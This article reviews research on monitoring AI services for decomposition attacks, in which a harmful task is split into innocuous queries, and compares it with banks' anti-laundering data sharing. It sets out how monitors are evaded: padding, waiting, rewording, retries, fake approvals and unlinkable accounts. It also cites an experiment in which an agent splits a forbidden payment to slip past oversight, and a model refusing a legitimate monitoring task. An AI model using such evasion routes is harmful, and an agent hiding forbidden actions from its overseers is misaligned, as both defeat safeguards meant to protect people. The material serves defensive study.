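The first, Project Aurora, compared monitoring the same payments at each bank alone, across all the banks in a country, and across banks in several countries. It used artificial records built to resemble real ones, with known laundering schemes hidden among them. According to BIS's *Project Aurora Phase 2*, the data covered more than 155,000 accounts at 29 institutions in six countries. The researchers trained algorithms to recognise the schemes. They tested both central and decentralised arrangements, with privacy technology that let the algorithms work on encrypted data, according to Finextra's *BIS explores use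 of data tech and collaboration to combat money laundering*.

Combining the banks' data helps because launderers have to move the money on after depositing it. If ten mules at ten banks each send $9,000 to the same account at an eleventh, each of the ten banks has a record of one unremarkable transfer. The eleventh has a record of ten payments from other banks' customers, which might be laundered money or wedding gifts. Only the combined records show that all ten senders deposited the same amount in cash that morning.

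Fintech Nexus reports that the combined approaches detected 60–75% of the laundering, compared with an average of under 25% for current methods. BIS summarises the gain as three times as much laundering detected, with up to 80% fewer false positives. If banks working alone found 20 of 100 launderers and raised 1,000 false alerts, about 2% of their alerts would be correct. If a combined approach found 60 and raised 200 false alerts, about 23% would be correct. That is the best case, since the largest cut in false alerts may not have come from the same test as the largest gain in detection.

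As in Lee's simulation, the designers decided how the criminals behave, but real launderers would change their methods once banks began to combine data. BIS says more work is needed, and the project's second phase is meant to move the findings towards real use.

### Hertha

Project Hertha, run by BIS's London centre and the Bank of England, tested a less ambitious arrangement that used the records a payment system already has instead of asking banks to combine theirs. BIS's *Working together to ensure financial integrity* points out that these systems provide a broad view of payers and payees because transfers between banks pass through them. The researchers wanted to know what such a system could detect from as little information as possible.

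BIS's *Identifying financial crime patterns in real-time retail payment systems* describes the test data, which were again synthetic but much larger, with 1.8 million accounts and 308 million transactions. The Paypers' *BIS and BoE test AI to spot financial crime in retail payments* reports that the system helped banks and other payment companies find 12% more illicit accounts than they would have found on their own. For new patterns of crime, the improvement was 26%.

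Hertha's 12% gain is far smaller than Aurora's threefold increase, but the two are not directly comparable, because the projects used different data and starting points, and Hertha deliberately used very little information about each payment. Hertha is probably the better guide to what a country could introduce soon, as the payment system already exists and banks would not have to give up much privacy. The larger gain on new patterns is also encouraging, since banks' existing rules are least likely to cover those. Finextra's *Bank of England tests AI to spot real time payment fraud* describes the project as promising but limited.

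### Permission to share

Banks generally can't freely tell one another about suspicious customers, because they owe those customers confidentiality. Some countries have laws that allow it. In the United States, section 314(b) of the 2001 Patriot Act protects financial institutions from lawsuits when they share information about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing. Taking part is voluntary, and an institution must first register with FinCEN.

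Singapore went further in 2024 with COSMIC, an information-sharing platform run by its central bank, which six large banks joined at the start. A bank can use it to ask another bank about a customer, volunteer information or put out an alert, but only when the customer's behaviour shows enough warning signs from an agreed list. This threshold protects ordinary customers' privacy, but a mule whose account looks normal at every bank may never trigger the sharing that would reveal the network. Aurora and Hertha were designed to address this problem.

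Governments can also use information sharing between banks for other purposes. Baltimore Star's *US widens bank reporting rules tied to immigration efforts* reports that in June 2026 the Treasury introduced measures to let institutions share customer information more quickly, as part of a wider immigration enforcement campaign. Sharing could also cause a customer whom one bank wrongly suspects to lose accounts at several, so it makes each false positive more harmful even if it reduces their number.

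### What AI services can copy

Most of these responses rely on something that finance has and AI services have only in part.

| Response | What it relies on in finance | Nearest equivalent for an AI service |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up one customer's transactions | A verified legal identity | Adding up requests from linked accounts |
| Banning the splitting itself | Criminal penalties and proof of purpose | Closing accounts that break the terms of use |
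| Secret or random thresholds | Confidentiality | The same |
| Counting attempts on one card | A fixed target and a network that handles every attempt | None for most misuse |
| Analysing payments across banks | A shared ledger | Analysing one company's own logs |
| Sharing suspicions | Legal protection and common identifiers | Voluntary sharing between companies |

Secret and random thresholds are the easiest to copy because they need no cooperation from anyone else. They would be useful mainly against distillation.

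Knowing each customer's legal identity would help against both kinds of misuse, but many AI services ask for little more than an email address, a phone number or a payment card. Even full identity checks would not stop mules, who lend their accounts to others. AI companies would also find this harder to prevent than banks do, because a mule who passes on a model's answers never has to handle stolen money and may see no harm in it.

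A law against splitting requests would be much harder to write than the law on structuring. Few people have an honest reason to arrange their cash deposits around a reporting threshold, so doing so is some evidence of purpose. But programmers routinely split large tasks into small requests because models often work better that way. Prosecutors would have to prove that the user intended to assemble something harmful, and by that point they could usually charge the user with the harm itself. A provider can close an account with much less proof, but that is a mild penalty for someone who can open another.

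The biggest difference is that AI companies have no shared ledger. An attacker can send one piece of a task to each of four companies, and none of them will have a record of the other three pieces. If the attacker runs one piece on a model on their own computer, no company will have a record of it. AI companies could pool their logs, as the banks did in Aurora's simulation, but those logs contain private conversations, which most users would consider far more sensitive than a list of payments.

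The ten mules' $9,000 deposits are no use to the launderer until they are combined, and network analysis can trace the transfers that combine them. In a decomposition attack, the attacker combines the answers on their own machine. Even a complete set of logs would show no transfers between accounts, so an investigator has to find the connection in the content of the requests.

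## Can a monitor recognise a harmful task in queries that each look harmless?

A service that can connect all of an attacker's requests still has to work out what they add up to. Sun and colleagues calculated that an ideal monitor, which knew exactly what each request supplied and who would collect the answers, could stop every decomposed task in their test without refusing any matched benign request. Real monitors have to infer the purpose from the text, which may reveal very little.

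In January 2025, someone detonated a bomb in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel after asking ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Brown and colleagues cite the case in their 2025 benchmark as an example of misuse spread across ordinary questions. The three questions look more worrying together than separately, but a sport shooter could ask all of them.

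### What early detectors looked for

Researchers first built stateful detectors to protect image classifiers. PRADA, from 2018, was designed to detect people copying a model by collecting its answers. It measured how far each new image was from the user's earlier ones and checked whether the distances followed a bell curve, as they did in ordinary use. Copying tools that generated artificial images produced a different pattern, but someone who copied a model using ordinary photographs might not.

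Someone who tries to fool an image classifier by trial and error sends many slightly altered versions of one image. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2020) describes a detector that compares each new image with earlier ones and raises an alarm when too many are nearly the same. In 2023, Feng and others got past detectors of this type by first sending test images to learn how similar two could be without causing an alarm, then making later images just different enough to avoid one.

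The pieces of a decomposed task needn't be artificial or repetitive, so a monitor has to consider what they mean.

### How current monitors remember

Suppose someone asks for the four functions of a harmful program over a week, among many other requests. The simplest stateful monitor prompts a language model to judge whether the new request and the earlier ones, or a summary of them, together form a harmful task. In 2025, Chen Yueh-Han and others built such a monitor, the Sequential Monitor, which uses a small, cheap model and reads only the user's requests.

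A ledger monitor uses two models. One turns the history into a list of neutral facts, such as "supplied a function that lists files". The other reads only this list and decides whether the items together form a harmful task. Once the fourth function has been supplied, the list contains all four, without the unrelated conversation around them.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that groups similar requests from all accounts. A standard monitor first scores each request for suspicion, from 0 to 1. The system then converts the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and adds it to the nearest cluster of earlier requests or starts a new one. If the request scores fairly high, or its cluster has collected enough suspicious requests, a language model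 reads the cluster's most suspicious requests together and decides whether to refuse. Comparing a request with a few thousand clusters takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier request.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, search past requests directly, without using accounts or a language model as judge. Ordinary embeddings would not help much, because a script that goes through folders has little in common with the other parts of a ransomware program. The researchers therefore trained a small model to place all the pieces of one harmful task close together, using a statement of the whole task as a link between them. TwinGate blocks a new request if its embedding z is close enough to that of any earlier request, that is, if

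max(z · zⱼ) > τ,

where zⱼ is the embedding of earlier request j and τ is the threshold. Before this test, a second model checks for ordinary similarity. A request that nearly repeats an earlier one gets the same verdict as before, so a common question doesn't become suspicious merely because many people ask it.

### How well monitors recognise the pieces

Brown's 2025 benchmark measured how detectable attackers were as well as how much help they gained. It used two sets of biology questions, one that leading models refuse and an older one that they answer. The researchers split both sets into sub-questions, and a detector had to tell which set each sub-question came from. The detector's task is harder than picking an attacker out of ordinary traffic because both sets deal with sensitive biology.

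The measure was AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Llama Guard 3, reading one prompt at a time, scored 0.60 on sub-questions and 0.71 on jailbreaks. Training it on a fifth of the data raised those scores to 0.76 and 0.89.

The researchers then gave detectors a user's history of 10 to 400 requests. The system picked the 30 most suspicious-looking requests and showed them together to a language model. This raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 for Llama 3 70B, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 for the much smaller Llama Guard. The larger model was evidently better at connecting the requests. The method needs one extra model call per request, which is affordable if the detector is much cheaper to run than the model it protects.

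An AUC of 0.86 is still too low to justify blocking people automatically. Sun and colleagues' judge did worse on a related problem, deciding whether a small set of requests completed a harmful task. Its AUC was 0.758, and a threshold low enough to catch every completed task also flagged 48.3% of the other sets. The judge was a mid-sized open model, and a stronger one would probably do better.

### Recognising the task in time

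A monitor may recognise a harmful task only after the model has supplied the last piece. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* tests for this with tasks from DecomposedHarm, the collection that accompanied the Sequential Monitor. The benchmark uses 582 harmful and 583 benign agent tasks. The harmful tasks have three to thirteen steps, with a median of seven.

In one example, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and sends the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls between those two messages. A flag at message 1 would interrupt an agent that had done nothing harmful, and one at message 71 would come too late. Some monitors separated harmful from benign tasks very well overall, with an AUC of 0.95, but all of them were poor at flagging the decomposed tasks at the right time. A monitor with a high AUC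 can therefore still flag a task because of its subject, long before anything harmful happens, or flag the harm only afterwards.

*One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor called TurnGate, trained to find the turn at which the answers become sufficient for a harmful task. It reads the whole conversation, including the answer the model is about to give. The same questions can be safe if the model replies in general terms and dangerous if it supplies the missing detail, and a monitor that reads only the questions can't distinguish these cases.

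To make training data, the researchers ran an automated attacker that chose each question based on the previous answers and tried another route when it got stuck. A second program marked the turn at which the attacker had enough information. They produced 8,000 harmful and 8,000 benign conversations from 400 aims of each kind in chemistry and cybersecurity. The benign conversations used much of the same technical vocabulary as the harmful ones. Training rewarded TurnGate for blocking at the marked turn and penalised it for blocking too early, too late or in a benign conversation.

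The results below are for conversations that began from aims not used in training.

| Monitor | Benign conversations left alone | Harmful ones blocked too late or never | Blocked too early | Blocked at the right turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2 reading the full conversation | 82.6% | 78.7% | 7.3% | 13.9% |
| Sequential Monitor with Qwen3-4B | 89.8% | 83.1% | 8.6% | 8.3% |
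| Sequential Monitor with GPT-5.2 | 64.8% | 41.2% | 29.6% | 29.2% |
| TurnGate | 83.4% | 17.7% | 40.9% | 41.4% |

TurnGate stopped about 82% of the harmful conversations in time, half of them earlier than necessary. It uses a model with only four billion parameters, so training on the right turn seems to have mattered more than size. But it also blocked 16.6% of the benign conversations. If one in 1,000 technical conversations like these were malicious, it would block about 200 benign conversations for every malicious one it stopped. It would presumably block a much smaller share of everyday conversations, since the researchers chose benign ones that resembled attacks.

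The comparison also favours TurnGate, because it was the only monitor in the table trained on the same automated attacker. When the researchers trained it only on chemistry and tested it on cybersecurity, it missed 50.3% of the harmful conversations, compared with 20.8% when they trained it on cybersecurity. A monitor on a real service would face many subjects that its training data didn't cover.

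A monitor that reads the answer also delays it. A chatbot normally displays its answer as the model writes it, but TurnGate has to hold the answer back until it is complete, or the user may read the dangerous part before TurnGate can block it. TwinGate avoids this delay by reading only the request, which it can do while the main model is still processing it. *THRD* (2026) has the monitor assess an answer after the user has received it and use the result at the next turn. This may be fine for a long conversation that gradually becomes harmful, but in a task split into four pieces it lets the user get one more piece.

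### Long histories

A longer history gives a monitor more evidence but also more material to misread. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this with records of an AI agent that pays a user's debts to friends. They added harmless emails and file searches to extend the records to more than 50,000 tokens, and hid a violation in some of them. In one type of violation, the agent split a prohibited payment of $9,500 into three transfers of $3,100, much like a money launderer structuring deposits.

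A standard monitor read the whole record and gave it a suspicion score from 1 to 5. When records were short, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored bad records clearly higher than otherwise identical good ones. Beyond 50,000 tokens, the difference almost disappeared, mainly because the good records' scores rose. With a ledger, the difference stayed above 1.5 points for most kinds of violation.

The ledger also helped avoid refusals. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to assess any of the split payments in the shorter records, apparently because it treated the question as a request to help with money laundering, but it did extract a neutral list of transfers. In some cases, the list was so neutral that the second model no longer detected anything wrong with the payments. The ledger did little to help Claude Haiku 3.5, the weakest model the researchers tried, with the harder kinds of violation.

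These experiments concern an agent that might misbehave, not a user who misuses one. Payments are also an easy case for a ledger because transfers can be added up. Code functions and chemistry answers can't be, so the second model must know which combinations are dangerous. Removing irrelevant text should still help. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* cites a 2026 study by Hills and others that also suggests this. An agent spread a hidden task across several code submissions, and monitors that simply saw more history missed it, while one that tracked the build-up of suspicion caught it.

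### Searching everyone's requests

Brown's clustering monitor was tested against an attack designed to reveal as little as possible in each conversation. A weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, received the full goal and assigned small tasks, described as ordinary engineering, to copies of GPT-5.2 that were given no other information. The weaker model solved none of a set of difficult hacking exercises alone, but solved 37–40% with the help of these copies. A standard monitor caught the attack only a fifth as often as it caught earlier agent attacks.

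The researchers hid these conversations among real records of coding agents and web chats. The table compares the clustering monitor with a standard monitor that used the same language model.

| Benign conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Benign conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
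| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The improvement is modest, and Brown and colleagues report that it narrows as benign traffic grows. In a stream of 272 harmful and 27,200 benign conversations, a false positive rate of 1.47% means refusing about 400 benign ones. Real traffic probably contains far more than 100 benign conversations for each harmful one. The researchers also counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any harmful request, regardless of how much the attacker had already obtained. With looser settings, the monitor caught 85% of attacks and, by one measure of delay, reduced the number of harmful turns before detection from 37 to 25. Detection after 25 harmful turns could interrupt a long break-in, but it would come too late to stop a task that takes four requests.

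The monitor added almost no delay to about 99% of requests because it rarely called the second language model. Six people with full knowledge of how it worked then spent two months attacking successive versions. They found that renaming files or changing the vocabulary could split one attack across several clusters, so the researchers made the monitor also check neighbouring clusters. The monitor also caught more ordinary jailbreaks than expected, because people who develop a jailbreak tend to send many variants of it.

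TwinGate used a larger test set of 3.62 million requests, which included pieces of 8,681 harmful tasks. It blocked at least one piece of more than 76% of the harmful tasks it had not seen in training, while wrongly blocking fewer than 0.2% of benign requests. At 0.2%, a service with 10 million benign requests a day would refuse 20,000 of them.

Sun and colleagues also argue that TwinGate makes each further piece harder to word. If every earlier piece rules out a share γ of the possible wordings for the next one, an attacker who words piece i at random needs about

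1 / (1 − γ)^(i − 1)

tries to get it through. The number grows exponentially, but a four-piece task doesn't give it much room to grow. With γ at 30%, the fourth piece takes about three tries. With γ at 90%, it takes 1,000. The argument therefore depends on a quantity that varies with the task. In the researchers' own tests, attackers who adapted to TwinGate succeeded 18% of the time.

TwinGate was trained and tested on automatically split tasks, and a monitor can learn the style of a splitting program instead of the purpose of a request. The researchers guarded against this by using the same three models to split harmful and benign tasks. This precaution is necessary because detectors can rely on superficial differences, as Sun and colleagues found in a later study with the same first author. All their matched benign requests shared a 162-character opening, which had made several detectors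 look almost perfect at separating them from attacks. Once the researchers deleted the opening, those detectors did little better than chance. Adapted versions of TwinGate and the clustering monitor also did very badly in that study when attackers used unlinkable accounts.

### Counting requests per topic

A velocity rule could count only requests about a sensitive topic. Suppose a service flags any account that sends three requests on one topic within a month, and an honest user sends 300 requests in that month. Suppose also that 1% of all honest requests are about the topic, which might be as broad as network security. If the requests were independent, 58% of such users would be flagged. If the topic were so narrow that only one honest request in 10,000 was about it, about four users in a million would be flagged.

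Real requests aren't independent. A toxicology student may ask dozens of questions on a topic that nobody else mentions, so nearly all the false positives would fall on specialists. Counting requests by narrow topic may also miss an attack. Listing files and encrypting them would ordinarily be classified as different topics, even though a harmful program does both for the same purpose. The service needs to read the content of requests, with something like TwinGate's training, to decide which ones to count together.

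Nobody seems to have compared a simple count of requests per topic and account with a monitor that reads the requests. *TwinGate* comes closest. It varied how many related earlier requests the monitor had to find before it blocked a new one, and kept false positives below 0.2% throughout.

| Related earlier requests needed | Harmful tasks caught | Average answers obtained before the first block |
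|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 1.65 |
| 2 | 73% | 2.40 |
| 3 | 51% | 3.11 |

Requiring more related requests before acting made the monitor worse on both measures. A payment company can wait for a seventh card because a thief has hundreds to test, but a monitor that acts only after three related requests has often let most of a small task through. But the test pooled requests from all users. A threshold of two or three might work better within a single account, where coincidences are rarer.

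Counts are more useful for deciding when to look closely. Brown's clustering monitor uses them this way. It calls the second language model if at least k earlier requests have passed a minimum suspicion score and the k highest scores in the cluster add up to more than a threshold, even when the new request doesn't look suspicious enough by itself. Suppose k is 3, the threshold is 1.2 and the minimum is 0.3. Three requests that score 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4 would trigger a review, though none would do so alone. This is close to a velocity rule with a topic as its identifier. The published comparison covers the whole monitor, so the count's own contribution is unknown.

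A velocity rule could also count refusals. In Brown's 2025 experiment, GPT-5 answered 48% of the sub-questions, so an attacker who sent twelve would have received about six refusals. Most honest users of a biology model probably receive fewer. A careful attacker could reduce the number of refusals by practising on another model with similar safeguards, but that takes more work.

Counting refusals would be particularly useful alongside a monitor like TurnGate. When TurnGate's automated attacker could try another route after each block, the attacker succeeded 26% of the time within five attempts and nearly 68% within 25. Closing the account after three blocks would prevent most of those later attempts, but it would also shut out some honest users. If TurnGate wrongly blocks 16.6% of a chemist's conversations at random, the chemist has a 22% chance of reaching three blocks in ten conversations.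 A temporary pause or a human review would be fairer than closure.

Counts are also hard to manipulate with persuasive text. Some people who attacked the clustering monitor inserted fake approvals into their requests to mislead the language model that reviewed the clusters. The monitor caught 528 of the 644 sessions with fake approvals (82%). A fake approval doesn't change the number of requests in a cluster, although clever wording can still lower the suspicion scores that determine which requests are counted.

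### Padding and waiting

An attacker can hide the pieces of a harmful task among harmless requests. The simplest defence in Brown's 2025 benchmark gave the detector only a user's most recent requests (fewer than 100). This worked well when half the requests were harmful, but an attacker who padded them with enough harmless requests could push the harmful ones out of that set. Keeping the 30 most suspicious requests instead solved that problem, but heavy padding still caused many more false positives.

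*Cognitive Firewall* (2026), which reviews monitors for multi-turn attacks, cites an analysis showing that an average risk score cannot be sufficient. Suppose an attacker sends four requests that score 0.6 and pads them with 396 that score 0.1. The average is 0.105, which looks ordinary. A count of requests that score at least 0.6 stays at four however much padding the attacker adds. But if 1% of honest requests also score that high, an honest user who sends 400 will have four on average, so the padding makes the attacker look like a busy honest user. The monitor then has to read the four requests and judge whether they belong together.

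Waiting between requests helps an attacker evade any monitor that discounts or discards old evidence. *Cognitive Firewall* notes that *THRD* gives older evidence less weight. If a service halved that weight every seven days, a request from four weeks ago would count for a sixteenth of its original score. But keeping all evidence at full weight would let old suspicions about honest users pile up, as they did in an early version of the clustering monitor, and customers may object to a company that searches years of their conversations.

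Storing past requests also costs money. TwinGate keeps its history in GPU memory, with 40 gigabytes for each of its two sets of embeddings. If each embedding took one kilobyte, this would be enough for 40 million requests, or about an hour of traffic for a service that receives a billion requests a day. A large company could buy far more memory or move older requests to slower storage, but it would still have to choose how far back to search.

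That choice works rather like a rate limit. Suppose a monitor can link an attacker's requests and reliably blocks any piece that follows a related one within H days. An attacker who needs n pieces must then wait at least H days between them, or

(n − 1) × H days

in total. With a 90-day memory, a four-piece task takes 270 days. A cap on all requests would have to be absurdly low to cause the same delay, while this limit would affect honest users only when the monitor mistook their requests for pieces of a harmful task.

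## What happens when the queries come from accounts that cannot be linked?

Suppose three new accounts each ask a model for one ordinary function on the same afternoon. They may belong to three programmers who have never met, or to one attacker who will join the answers into a harmful program. Either way, the service receives the same three requests from the same accounts. It can't observe the attacker joining the answers, because that happens on the attacker's own computer.

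Sun and colleagues proved this. A rule that decides from the service's records has the same information about the first request in both cases, so it makes the same decision, as long as any random numbers it uses are also the same. The records are then still identical when the second request arrives, so the rule makes the same decision again, and likewise for the third. If it allows all three answers, an attack succeeds in one case and three customers get the help they wanted in the other. If it blocks one, it either stops an attack or refuses an innocent programmer, and the records don't show which.

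When the same requests could have come from one person using several accounts or from several unrelated people, the service needs information from outside its records to tell the two cases apart, such as proof that two accounts belong to one person or evidence of what someone did with an answer. Asking a stronger model to judge the requests, drafting several answers to each, or retraining the monitor on the day's traffic would produce the same results in both cases.

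The proof rules out certainty, but a monitor could still do well if attackers usually behaved differently from honest users. The protection it can offer therefore depends on how similarly the two groups behave.

### The price of blocking without knowing who is asking

A service can always stop some attacks by refusing requests blindly. To find the smallest possible burden on benign users, Sun and colleagues imagined an ideal defender that knows which piece of which harmful task each request supplies. The attacker tries each piece once, and the defender cannot use the records to tell the attacker's request from matched benign requests for the same piece.

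Suppose ten people ask for a function and one of them is the attacker. If the service can't tell them apart, it has to refuse nine honest people to be sure of refusing the attacker. If only three honest people want another piece of the same task, the service should block that piece instead. The attacker needs every piece, so blocking the one that the fewest honest people want stops the task while refusing as few of them as possible.

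Let D be the number of matched benign requests for the rarest piece of each task, added up over all the tasks. Let B be the number of matched benign requests that the service is willing to block, on average, during one attack campaign. The lowest attack success rate it can achieve, measured on whichever task it protects worst, is

ASR = max(0, 1 − B/D).

The service reaches this minimum by making a single random choice. With probability B/D, it blocks everyone who asks for the rarest piece of any task, and otherwise it blocks nobody. No company would run such a policy, but no real monitor can do better under these conditions.

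The paper's example has 91 tasks made up of 365 pieces, with one matched benign request for each piece. D is then 91, and stopping every task means blocking 91 of the 365 benign requests, or 24.9%. If the service will block only 1% of them, B is 3.65 and the attacker succeeds 96% of the time.

More honest users don't change these percentages if demand for every piece grows equally. Uneven demand helps the defender a little. In the full dataset, each piece has between 10 and 53 matched benign requests, and stopping every task means refusing 17.5% of them. If the defender can refuse at most 1%, the attacker still succeeds about 94% of the time.

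A live service has to decide on each request before it knows which requests will come later, so it would refuse more benign requests than a planner who knew them all in advance. On one part of the data, a rule that kept a perfect record of every piece supplied, and blocked whichever request would complete a task, refused 22.4% of matched benign requests. The planner would have needed to refuse only 17.1%.

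The limit on leakage that Glukhov and colleagues proposed has a similar cost, because it withholds answers from honest users as well.

### Honest users who come back

The defense works much better if honest users return through accounts the service recognises. Suppose all honest requests for a certain function come from one established company, and the attacker asks for it from a new account. The service can block each account's first request for that function and allow later ones. The company then loses only one request, while the attacker, who asks just once from the new account, doesn't get the function.

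In the full dataset, this rule would stop every attack and block one honest request per task, or 91 out of 11,393 (0.8%). But if every honest request also came from a new account, the rule would have to block every honest request for the chosen pieces, and the share blocked would return to 17.5%, even though the requests themselves would be the same.

Real traffic presumably falls in between. The researchers tried 800 random ways of assigning the honest requests to accounts, allowing at most 1% of honest requests to be refused. The median attack success rate was 80%, and nine in ten assignments gave a rate between 36% and 91%. Nobody outside the AI companies knows where their traffic would fall in this range.

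An attacker can also get around the rule by asking a second time from the same account, because the rule covers only first requests.

### More attempts

If an attacker can make up to R attempts at each piece, the service has to block all R of them to deny it. It can't distinguish honest users who try again after a refusal, so they receive R refusals too. The lowest attack success rate becomes

ASR = max(0, 1 − β / (d[R − (R − 1)β])).

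Here β is the share of matched benign requests that the service blocks, counting retries, and d is the share of honest demand that goes to the rarest piece of each task, summed over all tasks. In the example with one honest request per piece, d is 91/365, or about 0.25. With β at 1% and a single attempt, the fraction is 0.01/0.25, so the attacker succeeds 96% of the time. With five attempts, the fraction is 0.01/(0.25 × 4.96), and the success rate rises to about 99.2%.

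Part of this rise comes from the way the formula counts harm to honest users. Five refusals of one person count as five, although the person has lost only one answer. Sun and colleagues also give a version that counts each honest user once, and only if all of that user's attempts fail. If f is the share of honest users who never get their answer, the result is

ASR = max(0, 1 − f/d),

and R disappears. With d at 0.25 and f at 1%, the attacker succeeds 96% of the time regardless of how many attempts the service allows. This seems a fairer measure of the harm to customers, and by this measure retries do nothing to the ideal defender, which blocks a chosen piece every time.

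Real monitors are far more vulnerable because their decisions depend on how a request is worded, so an attacker can reword a blocked request and try again. Suppose a monitor blocks each attempt at random half the time. An attacker who needs four pieces gets all of them 6% of the time with one attempt per piece, and 88% of the time with up to five attempts per piece.

### Who learns from a refusal

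The attacker learns from each response whether an approach worked. The service's operators learn much less, because they can't tell whether a blocked request came from an attacker or a legitimate programmer. They therefore can't use their own blocking decisions to improve the service's defenses.

To measure this advantage, the researchers gave a simulated attacker a standard learning method called Thompson sampling. Statisticians often explain it with slot machines that pay out at different, unknown rates. The player mostly chooses the machine that has paid best so far, but tries the others often enough to find out if one is better. The attacker learned only from whether the service answered or refused.

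Across 3,072 simulated settings, an attacker who learned from earlier attempts had a median success rate of 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for one who never changed approach. An attacker who knew the odds of every approach from the start reached 99.8%. The simulation assumed that the odds stayed fixed while the attacker learned. If a service changed its monitor every few days, what the attacker had learned would be less useful, but the service would still be unable to tell which of its blocks had been correct.

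Learning mattered much less against the actual monitors the researchers tested. Using a new account for every request already got almost everything through, and the learned approach produced different results in only four of 720 comparisons, by less than one percentage point.

### The experiment

The researchers began with 500 artificial cybersecurity programming tasks, which they ran only in a sealed test environment. They used nine to develop the method and screened the other 491. For the screening, they used two commercial models to test for refusals and an open model without safety training to stand in for the attacker's own model. They sent each piece of a task to a commercial service once, with no context, and a task qualified only if every answer passed automatic tests and the assembled program worked. The screening left 262 tasks.

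Language models produced the matched benign requests by rewriting each piece as a request from an ordinary user, varying the language, setting and type of organisation. A rewritten request counted only if the service's answer to it passed the same tests as the answer to the attacker's version. The main dataset contains the 91 tasks for which every piece had at least ten such requests, 11,393 in all. The researchers also collected 1.5 million unrelated requests, mostly from real chat logs.

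They then rotated the attacker's role over 64 rounds. In each round, a different request for a piece supplied the attacker's answer and the others belonged to honest users, so a monitor couldn't succeed by learning to recognise how the original attack requests were written.

They compared ten policies, including no defence, against their caps of 1% on matched benign requests blocked and 0.5% on unrelated ones. The researchers set each threshold on separate data and tested the policies on two groups of tasks, one similar to the training data and one from 11 task families not used to develop the defences. The table shows the results when the attacker made a single attempt at each piece.

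| Policy | Attack success, similar tasks | Matched benign requests blocked | Attack success, unseen families | Matched benign requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Classifier based on word patterns | 94.6% | 1.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian, a stateless filter | 100% | 0% | 99.0% | 0.3% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Clustering monitor | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
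| Monitor with a running summary | 97.6% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 64.7% |
| Language model given descriptions of harmful tasks | 94.4% | 1.4% | 48.6% | 19.0% |
| Ledger monitor | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Comparison with known pieces | 93.9% | 1.4% | 83.5% | 4.6% |
| Exact list of what each request supplies | 0% | 22.3% | 0% | 25.5% |

Every policy stayed within the 0.5% cap on blocking unrelated requests, but those that reduced attack success below 97% blocked too many matched benign requests. On the unseen families, the monitor with a running summary refused almost two thirds of the honest users who wanted the same pieces, so its results there are less impressive than they look. Its threshold was reasonable on familiar tasks but far too strict on new ones.

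Choosing better thresholds after seeing the answers helped only a little. When the policies could refuse at most 1% of honest requests, the lowest attack success rate on the unseen families was 96.3%. With a 10% limit, it was 60.3%. Across 1,381 settings, the policies typically blocked the attacker's requests only about 3% more often than honest requests for the same pieces.

The last policy in the table is the most informative because it used the researchers' own list of what each request supplied, so it made no mistakes about content. With one ledger for all users, it stopped every attack but blocked about a quarter of the matched benign requests. With a separate ledger for each account, it blocked no benign requests but also stopped no attacks, because the attacker used a new account every time.

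Allowing retries removed most of the limited protection these policies gave. When each piece had many matched benign requests, every policy within the caps let at least 99.4% of attacks succeed on the first attempt and 100% succeed within two. When each piece had only one matched benign request, 40% of attacks succeeded on a single attempt against the monitor with a running summary, and 65% succeeded against the ledger monitor. With five attempts, those rates rose to 84% and 100%.

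The researchers also checked that their test could detect a defence that worked. Against a simpler, fixed attack, comparison with known pieces stopped every attempt, and the word-pattern classifier held the success rate to about 9%. With a single retry, the attack's success rate rose to almost 99% against either defence.

### Weak monitors

The poor results for most of the monitors are weaker evidence than they look. To keep costs down, the four that used a language model as a judge all used the same very small two-billion-parameter model. It read only the first 400 characters of each request, although a typical matched benign request was more than 6,000 characters long. In nearly all of these benign requests, the first 400 characters contained background about an imaginary workplace but not the question.

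TwinGate did no better, because its settings let it read only about 4% of a typical request. Even after the researchers fixed the settings and removed the added background, the monitors couldn't tell the attacker's requests from honest ones, as one would expect from the proof. But the experiment provides little evidence of how well a strong monitor would recognise the pieces.

TwinGate's earlier results were much better partly because it was tested differently. Sun and colleagues measured its false positives on ordinary benign requests, few of which would have supplied a piece of a harmful task. Even if the false positive rate is below 0.2% on such traffic, it could be very high among the few people who need the same function as an attacker.

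### How realistic are the matched requests?

The theory assumes that honest users want every piece the attacker needs. That is plausible for a function that lists files, but some tasks may include a piece that hardly anyone else wants. Suppose honest users ask for the four pieces of a task 1,000, 400, 50 and 2 times. Blocking the rarest piece would refuse two of their 1,452 requests, or 0.14%, well within the 1% cap. If nobody else wants a piece, the service can block it without refusing any honest requests, as long as its operator knows the piece is dangerous.

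The way the researchers chose tasks leaves out such cases, because every piece had to have at least ten matched benign requests. Language models wrote those requests, and one system wrote 98% of them. The requests show that an honest version of each piece is possible, but not that people send it. A company could learn more by searching its own logs for the rarest piece of each harmful task it worries about.

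Some pieces also appear in more than one harmful task, so the service can stop several tasks by blocking one kind of request. The researchers found that this helps only modestly. When they made 80% of the pieces shared, stopping every task meant blocking 13.4% of matched benign requests, down from 17.5%.

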